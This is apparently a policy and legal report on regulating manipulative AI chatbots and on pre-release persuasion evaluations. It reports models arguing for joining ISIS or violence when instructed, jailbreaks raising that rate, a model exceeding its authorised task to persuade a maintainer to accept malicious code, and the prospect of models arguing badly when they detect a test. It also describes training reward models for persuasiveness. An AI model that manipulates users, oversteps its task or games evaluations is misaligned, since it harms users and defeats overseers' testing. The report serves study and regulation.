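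The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendment did not suspend the existing prohibitions but gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. The delay applies to AI systems intended to influence how people vote, which are on the high-risk list. A campaign's persuasive chatbot may be lawful under Article 5 and still need risk management and human oversight once those rules apply.

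The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these bans took effect on 2 December. Their wording offers a model for a different kind of manipulation ban, because an authority doesn't have to show that the images harmed anyone. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the bans cover providers that intend the system to produce such material. They also cover providers that lack reasonable safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Providers may still develop the underlying technical capability.

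A similar ban on manipulation could apply to a chatbot that testers can repeatedly get to deceive or pressure its users, if the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Regulators would then not have to prove an impaired decision or significant harm, the hardest elements of Article 5(1)(a). But manipulation is usually harder to identify than nudity in an image, and two inspectors may disagree about whether a chatbot's plea not to log off is manipulative. The test would work best for deception, because inspectors can compare the chatbot's statements with the facts.

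### American consumer protection law

American federal law comes closer to penalizing the act alone, at least in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company for deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular consumer lost money.

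This avoids much of the difficulty with the shopping assistant. If the assistant presents its advice as impartial while following a hidden instruction to favour one blender, the instruction and some sample conversations may be enough evidence. The FTC doesn't need to find a buyer who noticed or work out which buyers would have chosen the same blender anyway.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial, so a practice that costs two million buyers $40 each would be easier to act against than under Article 5. For a companion chatbot that pressures users to keep talking, the FTC would have to show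 the likely injury, so part of the difficulty of forecasting harm would remain.

For a first violation of the general ban on deception, the FTC can usually order a company to stop but can't fine it. It can seek fines if the company breaks that order or a specific FTC rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common way of recovering consumers' money. A company that expects only an order to stop may find it profitable to manipulate customers until the order arrives, even if it is likely to be caught. Many state consumer protection laws do allow penalties for a first violation.

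The FTC's powers also don't extend to ordinary political campaigning, because a false claim about a candidate made to win votes is not a deceptive commercial practice.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York's has required operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

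California's law took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also publish their procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

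An inspector can check most of these requirements without judging whether a chatbot is manipulative, for example by confirming that a notice appears and that a message about suicide produces a crisis number. An earlier version of the California bill would have gone further by restricting rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. The final law does little to stop a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for leaving, as long as the chatbot doesn't pretend to be human and handles talk of suicide properly.

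Part of the difficulty is deciding what to prohibit. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from a legal research institute, notes that lawmakers can easily confuse addiction with high engagement, and that often only the companies under suspicion have the data needed to distinguish them. Requiring a notice avoids this problem but may achieve little, because most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software, and warnings had little effect on behaviour in the shopping and investment experiments.

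### True but one-sided arguments

Rules against deception work best when a regulator can identify a false statement or a hidden fact. A shopping assistant could make five accurate claims about one blender and say nothing about a better one. American law can apply if the omission makes the advice misleading, and concealing a commission may be enough. Once the assistant discloses the commission, a regulator has much weaker grounds to object, even if buyers still follow the advice, as many did in the e-book experiment despite the labels.

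Rules that ban specific psychological tactics may miss much of the harm. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant with a hidden aim did about as much harm without such tactics as with them, so banning them would have protected hardly anyone. A duty to disclose the aim would fit this finding better, though the experiment didn't test whether disclosure would help.

One-sided argument is normal and expected in politics. The Commission's guidelines treat lawful persuasion as outside Article 5, and AI systems seem to persuade voters mainly by making many factual claims. If those claims are accurate, a system can change a great many votes without breaking any of these rules. That may be the right result, since elections depend heavily on one-sided political argument. But it means a ban on manipulation can't also limit the total influence of AI over voters.

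### Limits from free-speech law

American courts allow governments to ban misleading commercial advertising, so deception rules for shopping assistants are fairly secure. Political speech has much stronger protection, even when false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Several justices contrasted such lies with fraud and defamation, where the law also requires some recognised harm.

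Federal courts have blocked Hawaii and California laws against election deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, audio or video). LawAI reports that the courts thought the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. One of the California laws applied to deceptive content that was "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of election. In 2024, federal judge John Mendez objected that this went well beyond defamation. A "reasonably likely" standard lets European authorities act before harm occurs, but in American cases about political speech it can help make a law unconstitutional.

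LawAI also gives election interference as an example of a harm that calls for prevention, because voters can't undo an election. Early action would therefore be most valuable in a case where the US Constitution makes it hardest.

EU law protects free expression too, but it allows legislators to restrict it if the restriction is proportionate. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, legislators defend the new bans as proportionate because the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and both bans require only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes. A ban on manipulative political argument would be much harder to define so narrowly.

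Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech remains unsettled in the United States, and the judge in the *Garcia* case left the question open. If it is protected, a duty to disclose facts is easier to defend constitutionally than a ban on what the chatbot may say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require businesses to include factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising, for instance to prevent deception. A notice that a user is talking to an AI seems to be information of this kind.

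Courts are less certain to uphold a duty to test and report. A federal appeals court ruled against parts of two California laws in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court thought both requirements would likely force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

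A law requiring developers to report how "manipulative" their chatbots are could meet the same objection. Requiring a measured result, such as how often a chatbot denied being an AI in a standard set of conversations, would be safer. If the state then blocked a chatbot's release because it argued too persuasively, the law would again restrict speech, and courts would probably examine it as strictly as a ban.

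### Seeing the conduct

Penalising manipulation itself removes the need to prove an injury, but someone still has to observe it. Cohen points out that people learn to recognise common sales tricks, such as prices ending in 99 cents, because everyone sees them and journalists write about them. Influence tailored to one person doesn't get that public scrutiny.

This may be manageable for the shopping assistant. In the blender example, only three harms in a thousand led to payment, so a fine equal to that payment would deter more if the authorities caught more than three manipulated sales in a thousand. They could catch far more by obtaining the assistant's instructions, since a single instruction affects every sale. The FTC can demand information from companies without first accusing them of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about their companion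 chatbots.

A fault that appears only in rare conversations is harder to find. If a companion chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 10,000, investigators would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. They might find the fault sooner by posing as distressed users, but they could miss behaviour that develops over months of intimacy.

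Shavell notes that putting a police officer in every car could prevent bad driving but would be absurdly expensive. Monitoring chatbots this closely would be quite cheap, because software could read every conversation and report the suspicious ones. But people tell companion chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and a regulator that read all of it would seriously harm the people it was trying to protect.

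## What evaluations before release can measure

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer, regulator or outside researcher runs on a model before its release. Such tests would reduce regulators' need to read private conversations. The testers set up the conversations themselves, so they don't need a victim or access to users' messages. They can also compare people who talked to the model with people who didn't, which a plaintiff cannot do in her own case.

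### Willingness, propensity and efficacy

Willingness is whether a model will try to persuade someone when instructed to. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative techniques under given instructions. Efficacy is how much a conversation with it changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. A model might agree to argue for a conspiracy theory but use no manipulative techniques and convince nobody.

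| Measure | Who talks to the model | Who scores the result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Another model playing a user | An AI grader | Whether anyone would be convinced |
| Propensity | People, or a model playing a user | An AI grader | Whether the techniques work |
| Efficacy | Volunteers, with a control group for comparison | The volunteers, through their answers and choices | Whether the influence was manipulative |

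An AI grader can judge willingness and propensity because both show in what the model writes. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) argues that automated tests can find persuasive arguments but can't measure their efficacy, which also depends on who the user is and what they already thought. Her team regards randomised trials with people as the gold standard.

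Some tests use a language model to simulate the reader. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one model tries to get another to donate money. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) object in *It's the Thought that Counts* that such tests assume language models respond as people do, an assumption many researchers dispute.

Asking people to rate arguments doesn't measure efficacy either. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Paid raters compared these replies with human ones that had changed the poster's mind. They thought the AI's reply was more likely to succeed in 83% of cases. But the posters never saw the AI's replies, so nobody knows whether the raters were right.

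### Whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval uses three models. The first is instructed to convince a user of a statement. The second plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is 20 or less out of 100. The third reads the conversation and judges whether the first model's latest message is an attempt to persuade. The test covers 600 statements, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and arguments for undermining human control of AI or committing serious crimes.

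Many leading models often argued for harmful acts when prompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS after the user had called the group's actions destructive. GPT-4o-mini suggested that hitting strangers with a wrench could be a "wake-up call" for society. A small Llama model refused to promote fake orphanages. Jailbreaking, which means using specially designed prompts to get round a model's safeguards, made models argue for harmful acts more often.

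This method lets researchers test arguments for terrorism without exposing anyone to them. It also counts failed attempts, which makes sense because an argument that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable. Human reviewers largely agreed with the AI grader about what counted as an attempt. But a polite, accurate argument also counts, so the result doesn't measure manipulation. Kowal and colleagues call what they measure propensity, although Akbulut and colleagues use that word for the frequency of manipulative techniques.

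The test also relies on direct instructions, but a model may try to persuade people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had authorised and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This resembles the password case, except that no criminal instructed the model. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

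### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's study, published in March 2026, measured both propensity and efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with a total of 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two food supplements.

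About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. For half of this second group, the model had hidden instructions to promote one option with specific manipulative techniques. For the rest, it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make up facts.

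Participants gave their opinion again and then had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also donate some of their bonus pay to a campaign group, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the middle of the scale to the side that the model or cards promoted. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The table shows the odds of each outcome after talking to Gemini, divided by the odds after reading the cards.

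| Outcome and instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened, told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Belief strengthened, goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped, told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief flipped, goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79† |
| Signed petition or sought advice, told to manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20† | 1.07† |
| Signed petition or sought advice, goal only | 1.25 | 1.16† | 1.05† |
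| Committed money, told to manipulate | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |
| Committed money, goal only | 1.25† | 1.38 | 1.02† |

† The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference from the cards.

In the finance experiments, 65% of people flipped their beliefs when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The odds ratio is 3.44, but the rate is only 1.9 times as high, just short of the doubling that some courts look for as proof of causation. The rate of strengthened beliefs was well over double, at 49% compared with 17%.

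Effects on action were mostly smaller than effects on belief. In the policy experiments, about 15% of people who talked to Gemini gave money, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, and chance could explain the difference. A test that measures only opinions may therefore overestimate what a model can get people to do.

### How reliable the propensity figures are

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used an AI grader to look for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They applied it only to the policy conversations. The grader found at least one technique in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

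The 8.8% matters more for ordinary businesses. A shop that tells its assistant to sell a particular blender has given it a goal, and the assistant may manipulate customers to meet it, even though nobody at the shop asked for that. A law that depended on the shop's intent would probably not cover this, but a test could detect it before customers used the assistant.

But the grader is reliable only in clear cases. It was right about 95% of the time when the answer was obvious. On difficult examples, it matched lay raters only 57% of the time, not far above what guessing might achieve on a yes-or-no question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the grader and slightly below zero with the lay raters. Better software alone won't solve this, because people don't agree on what it should look for.

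The result also depends on who talks to the model. When simulated users replaced volunteers, the rate of manipulative responses rose to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. A developer could more than halve its model's score by testing with volunteers instead of simulated users, and two models' scores are comparable only if both are tested with the same users.

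### Why propensity can't replace efficacy

In the policy experiments, telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative responses. But it changed the minds of about 49% of the people who initially held the opposing view, compared with 46% when Gemini was given only a goal, a difference that chance could explain. Sabour and colleagues found a similar result when they gave an assistant with a hidden aim a list of psychological tactics.

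People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't assign techniques at random. A model may appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting.

The health experiments gave a different result. Gemini flipped 55% of people when it had instructions to manipulate and 41% when it had only a goal. With the cards, 46% flipped. The instructions made a difference, but it is unclear whether the manipulative techniques were the reason, because the grader did not read those conversations. The study therefore shows that the frequency of manipulative techniques is a poor guide to how many people a model will sway, but not that manipulation is harmless.

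This weakens one argument for rules about process. El-Sayed and colleagues hoped that curbing manipulative techniques would also prevent many bad outcomes. But a developer could remove most appeals to guilt from a model and leave its influence on voters almost unchanged. Regulators therefore need to test a model's propensity to manipulate if they want to enforce a rule against manipulation, and they need evidence of its efficacy if the rule is about harm.

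### Differences between subjects and countries

Gemini was far more persuasive than written information on finance but not much more so on health, so a regulator who tested only one of these topics would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose. The model's safeguards on medical topics may explain part of the difference, since participants found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others.

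The health cards may also have been more persuasive. They presented their claims as reviews by members of a focus group, and they changed more people's minds than the cards on finance or policy did. More persuasive cards lower the odds ratio even if the model is just as persuasive. A rule that uses such a figure would therefore have to specify the cards as well as the model, or developers could lower the ratio by writing better cards.

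Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most differences between American and British participants were not significant. In the health and policy experiments, people in India were more likely to sign up for something or commit money, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that test results from one country may not hold in another. This is sensible advice, but their comparison doesn't quite establish it, because they pooled people who had talked to Gemini with people who had only read the cards. The comparison shows that participants in India responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not whether Gemini's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller there. The policies and funds also differed between countries.

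### What makes a model persuasive

A test result is more useful if testers know what could change it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. It measures persuasion as the difference in average opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

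Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 extra points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. So a routine update may change a model's persuasiveness more than a move to a much larger model would, and a test of the old version wouldn't detect that change.

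Giving models personal information about the user added only 0.4 points. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Testers who write a mediocre prompt will therefore underestimate how persuasive a model can be. Testers who have volunteers read a single message will also underestimate it, because conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written text.

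The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In their most successful method, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would change the user's mind the most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models otherwise achieved. It made Llama 3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

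Anyone can download a model like Llama 3.1-8B and modify it, so a test before release can't establish an upper limit on how persuasive it will become. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* quotes the researchers warning that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the large developers' safeguards.

Copying the method would be harder than that warning suggests. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had measured how far people changed their minds. Few others have such data, and the AI Security Institute withheld most transcripts from its 2026 experiments, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

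The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Researchers found this by using AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. Testing accuracy before release is promising because users are poor at judging it. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong.

### Tests against expert humans

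A ten-point shift on a scale means little without a comparison. In their June 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader without knowing which. The first three experiments covered British policy issues. The table gives the effects in points relative to a chat about a neutral subject.

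| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

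The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

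The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

A deployer can change the length and speed of a model's responses after the developer has tested it, so a test result describes the model in a particular configuration. A company that wanted a less persuasive chatbot could shorten its answers, though users who want long ones might object. A tie with some of the world's best debaters is not very reassuring either, because software can hold a million such conversations at once.

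The final experiment measured donations of real money. Eighteen canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. This is better evidence about behaviour than a change on an opinion scale, though giving away part of a bonus is much easier than giving away savings.

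### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Reports of misuse show that people are already trying to use AI for harmful influence. The AI Security Institute lists extremist groups that use it to expand recruitment and state-linked workers who use it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. The institute notes that such reports don't show how effective the AI was. Its own studies, with more than 80,000 participants, measure effects, but under artificial conditions.

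Participants in these studies were attentive because they were paid. The policy conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would argue with a stranger's text message for that long. If a campaign messaged a million voters, 2% of them had a full conversation, and 5% of those changed their vote, the campaign would change 1,000 votes. At these invented rates, winning over 10,000 of an opponent's supporters would take ten million messages.

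Laboratory experiments may overstate how persuasive an AI is, because people who volunteer for them may be easier to persuade than people who wouldn't. They may also understate it, because participants usually talk to a chatbot they haven't used before. A companion chatbot that someone has used for a year may have more influence, which a fifteen-minute experiment can't measure. According to Gausen, longer studies found that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

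The effects on opinion fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

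Whether the fading of the effect reduces the harm depends on when the person acts. A voter who changes her mind in March may change it back before November, but a campaign can contact her in the last week. A shopper buys the blender within minutes, and she has spent the money even if she later loses interest in it. Users of companion chatbots have new conversations every day, which might renew the effect or strengthen it, but researchers have yet to test this properly.

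Experiments also usually present only one side of a question. In an election, the other candidate replies, possibly using the same AI model, and the two campaigns may partly cancel out. But a shopper who asks one assistant for advice doesn't hear from the maker of a better product, so a one-sided experiment is fairly realistic in her case.

The most serious injuries are the hardest to study. For ethical reasons, these experiments put only opinions and small bonuses at stake. It is unclear which way the low stakes bias the results. People may be more careful when they have a lot to lose, but fear or loneliness may make them less careful.

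Even an ethical trial could easily miss a rare danger. Suppose one in 10,000 users is so vulnerable that a companion chatbot could seriously harm them. About 6,800 people talked to Gemini in the Google DeepMind study, so there is an even chance that a trial of that size would include no such user. Average effects are useful for studying shopping and voting, where small changes across many people add up, but much less useful for studying suicide.

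### How much reach matters

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that it will make as much difference as some fear. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting someone's attention is the difficult part. He also considers a shift of ten points modest, like that of someone who enters a bar mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

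Cost estimates partly support Simon's view. He cites research by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. For $1 million, a campaign could win over 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This could matter in a close race, but it improves on existing campaigns rather than creating a new kind of power.

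People might also learn to discount arguments that come from AI, though there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The best reply to Simon is that many AI systems already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start the conversation themselves. A developer that wanted to influence them would not have to buy advertisements or send text messages. If a chatbot had 100 million users and a slight bias changed the vote of one in 1,000, it would change 100,000 votes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power this way by deciding which positions their models argue for.

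Simon's caution is therefore most convincing for campaigns that have to find an audience. It is weaker for shopping assistants, whose customers arrive ready to buy, and for companion chatbots, whose users come back every day. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model is in conversation, but how many people it reaches depends on who deploys it and where. Regulators would need information about both persuasiveness and reach to estimate the total harm.

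Some attackers, however, need to persuade only one person. An intruder who wants a password can have an AI agent write to a thousand employees, and he succeeds if one of them sends it, even if she realises her mistake the next day.

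## Making an evaluation result a legal trigger

A persuasion test has legal effect only if a rule gives it one. A statute might, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that changes the minds of more than a set share of participants in a trial. The trial result would trigger the requirement, so the authorities could act before anyone was harmed.

A usable trigger can be observed before release, has a known link to harm, is hard to game, is cheap enough to check, and has consequences set by law. The sprinkler rule for restaurants meets all five conditions. An inspector can see whether the sprinklers are there, and fire records show how much damage they prevent. An owner can't easily fake them, the check costs $500 in Shavell's example, and a restaurant without them pays a fine.

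### How persuasion tests measure up

Testers can observe a model's persuasiveness before release, so persuasion tests meet the first requirement. But a test's result applies only to the version of the model tested and the setting the testers chose.

The link to harm is weaker for persuasion scores than for missing sprinklers, because no records connect a model's score in a persuasion trial with injuries among its users the way fire records connect missing sprinklers with burnt restaurants. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because it counts everyone who changed their mind, whether a trick or a good argument persuaded them. A law that relied on this measure alone would restrict some models merely for being convincing.

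A developer that runs its own test can also influence the result through its choice of topics, prompts and comparison cards. It might train the model to argue badly whenever a conversation looks like a test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it recognised a laboratory emissions test. A regulator can make gaming harder by choosing the topics and cards itself, keeping them secret until the test and having outsiders write the prompts. It would have to change the topics regularly, which would make it harder to compare models from different years.

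Testing is cheap by the industry's standards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 participants, who would have cost about $6,000 at an assumed $10 each. But small trials give imprecise results. Suppose the 421 participants who talked to a model had been split evenly between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, and the older model had changed half of its users' minds. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the newer model changed about 64% of minds. To detect a rise from 50% to 53%, testers would need about 4,400 people for each model. They would still cost less than $100,000 at $10 each, and delaying the release would probably cost more.

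Legislators must decide what should follow from a bad result. The right answer depends partly on how often the test is wrong.

### A threshold example

Suppose that 1,000 models take a test and 100 of them are dangerous, meaning that they would do serious harm if released without restrictions. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Test result | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total | Share that are dangerous |
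|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |

The test gives the right answer for 89% of models, yet a flagged model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

Let H be the harm that a restriction averts if the model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of the restriction, including the benefits that users lose, which society bears whether or not the model is dangerous. Restricting a flagged model is worthwhile if

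0.47 × H > C

so the harm averted must be more than about twice the cost.

This result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% are dangerous, the same test flags 8 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones. Only 7% of flagged models are then dangerous, and H must be more than 13 times C. Nobody knows what share of persuasive AI models are dangerous, and developers release too few leading models for a regulator to estimate it by counting.

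Blocking a release is only one possible response to an evaluation result. The next table compares five responses, assuming that a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm. All the costs and benefits are invented.

| Consequence | Cost | Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds | Average net benefit for a flagged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the result to a regulator | $0.1 million | $5 million | 2% | $2.3 million |
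| Monitor use after release | $1 million | $20 million | 5% | $8.4 million |
| Add safeguards | $9 million | $60 million | 15% | $19.2 million |
| Delay the release | $10 million | $30 million | 33% | $4.1 million |
| Block the release | $50 million | $100 million | 50% | −$2.9 million |

Blocking flagged models would do slightly more harm than good here, because 47% of them are dangerous and blocking requires at least 50%. Any of the milder measures would be worthwhile, and safeguards would do the most good. Reporting is worthwhile even for cleared models, 2.4% of which are dangerous, so on these figures developers should have to report every result, not just the bad ones.

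A milder consequence also justifies a lower threshold. Suppose that lowering the score at which the test flags a model raises the share of dangerous models it flags from 80% to 95%, and the share of harmless ones from 10% to 40%. The test then flags 285 more models, of which 15 (5.3%) are dangerous. That share is high enough to justify monitoring the additional models, but not adding safeguards to them. The law could therefore require monitoring at the lower threshold and safeguards at the higher one.

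### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several developers already use capability thresholds to decide what to do before a release. Google added one for manipulation in September 2025, in the third version of its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls such a threshold a critical capability level. It labels the one for manipulation exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

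Google tests each new frontier model before its first general release. It also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, Google has to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the model goes on sale. Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft, though less strictly than a model that can automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can develop defences.

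Legislators could borrow much from this system, but some of its rules would work poorly as law. For example, Google may accept more risk from its own model if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, because its own release then adds little danger. That is reasonable for one company, but if the law allowed every developer the same excuse, each could point to another and none would have to act.

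The rule for retesting also has a gap. After a model is trained further, Google decides whether it needs a full new assessment by looking at features such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and Google may run shorter versions of its risk tests. But an update could make a model more persuasive without raising its general scores, so Google might not run a new trial with volunteers.

In April 2026 Google also added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for some risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. These thresholds bring lighter duties, much as in the example's two-threshold system.

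Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did not reach the critical level for manipulation. Google reported that the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than information cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the results did not come near the alert thresholds. The report gives no figure for those thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far below them the results were. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers.

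Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when testers told it to persuade a simulated user and when they asked it to help the user decide. Google said it would keep monitoring this and consider further safeguards. The increase did not count towards the critical level because Google relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model has reached it. Under a rule against process harm, the same increase would have been a warning sign.

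Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers manipulation at much greater length and again includes independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate headings for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind representative, asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, pointed to the company's tracking of the capability and its new evaluations.

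xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also tests for manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation as a dual-use capability, one with both beneficial and harmful uses, alongside cybersecurity and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion before Google did, but later dropped it. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models' persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical news article, one rated high matched the most effective national campaigners, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still rated high or critical after it had added safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium.

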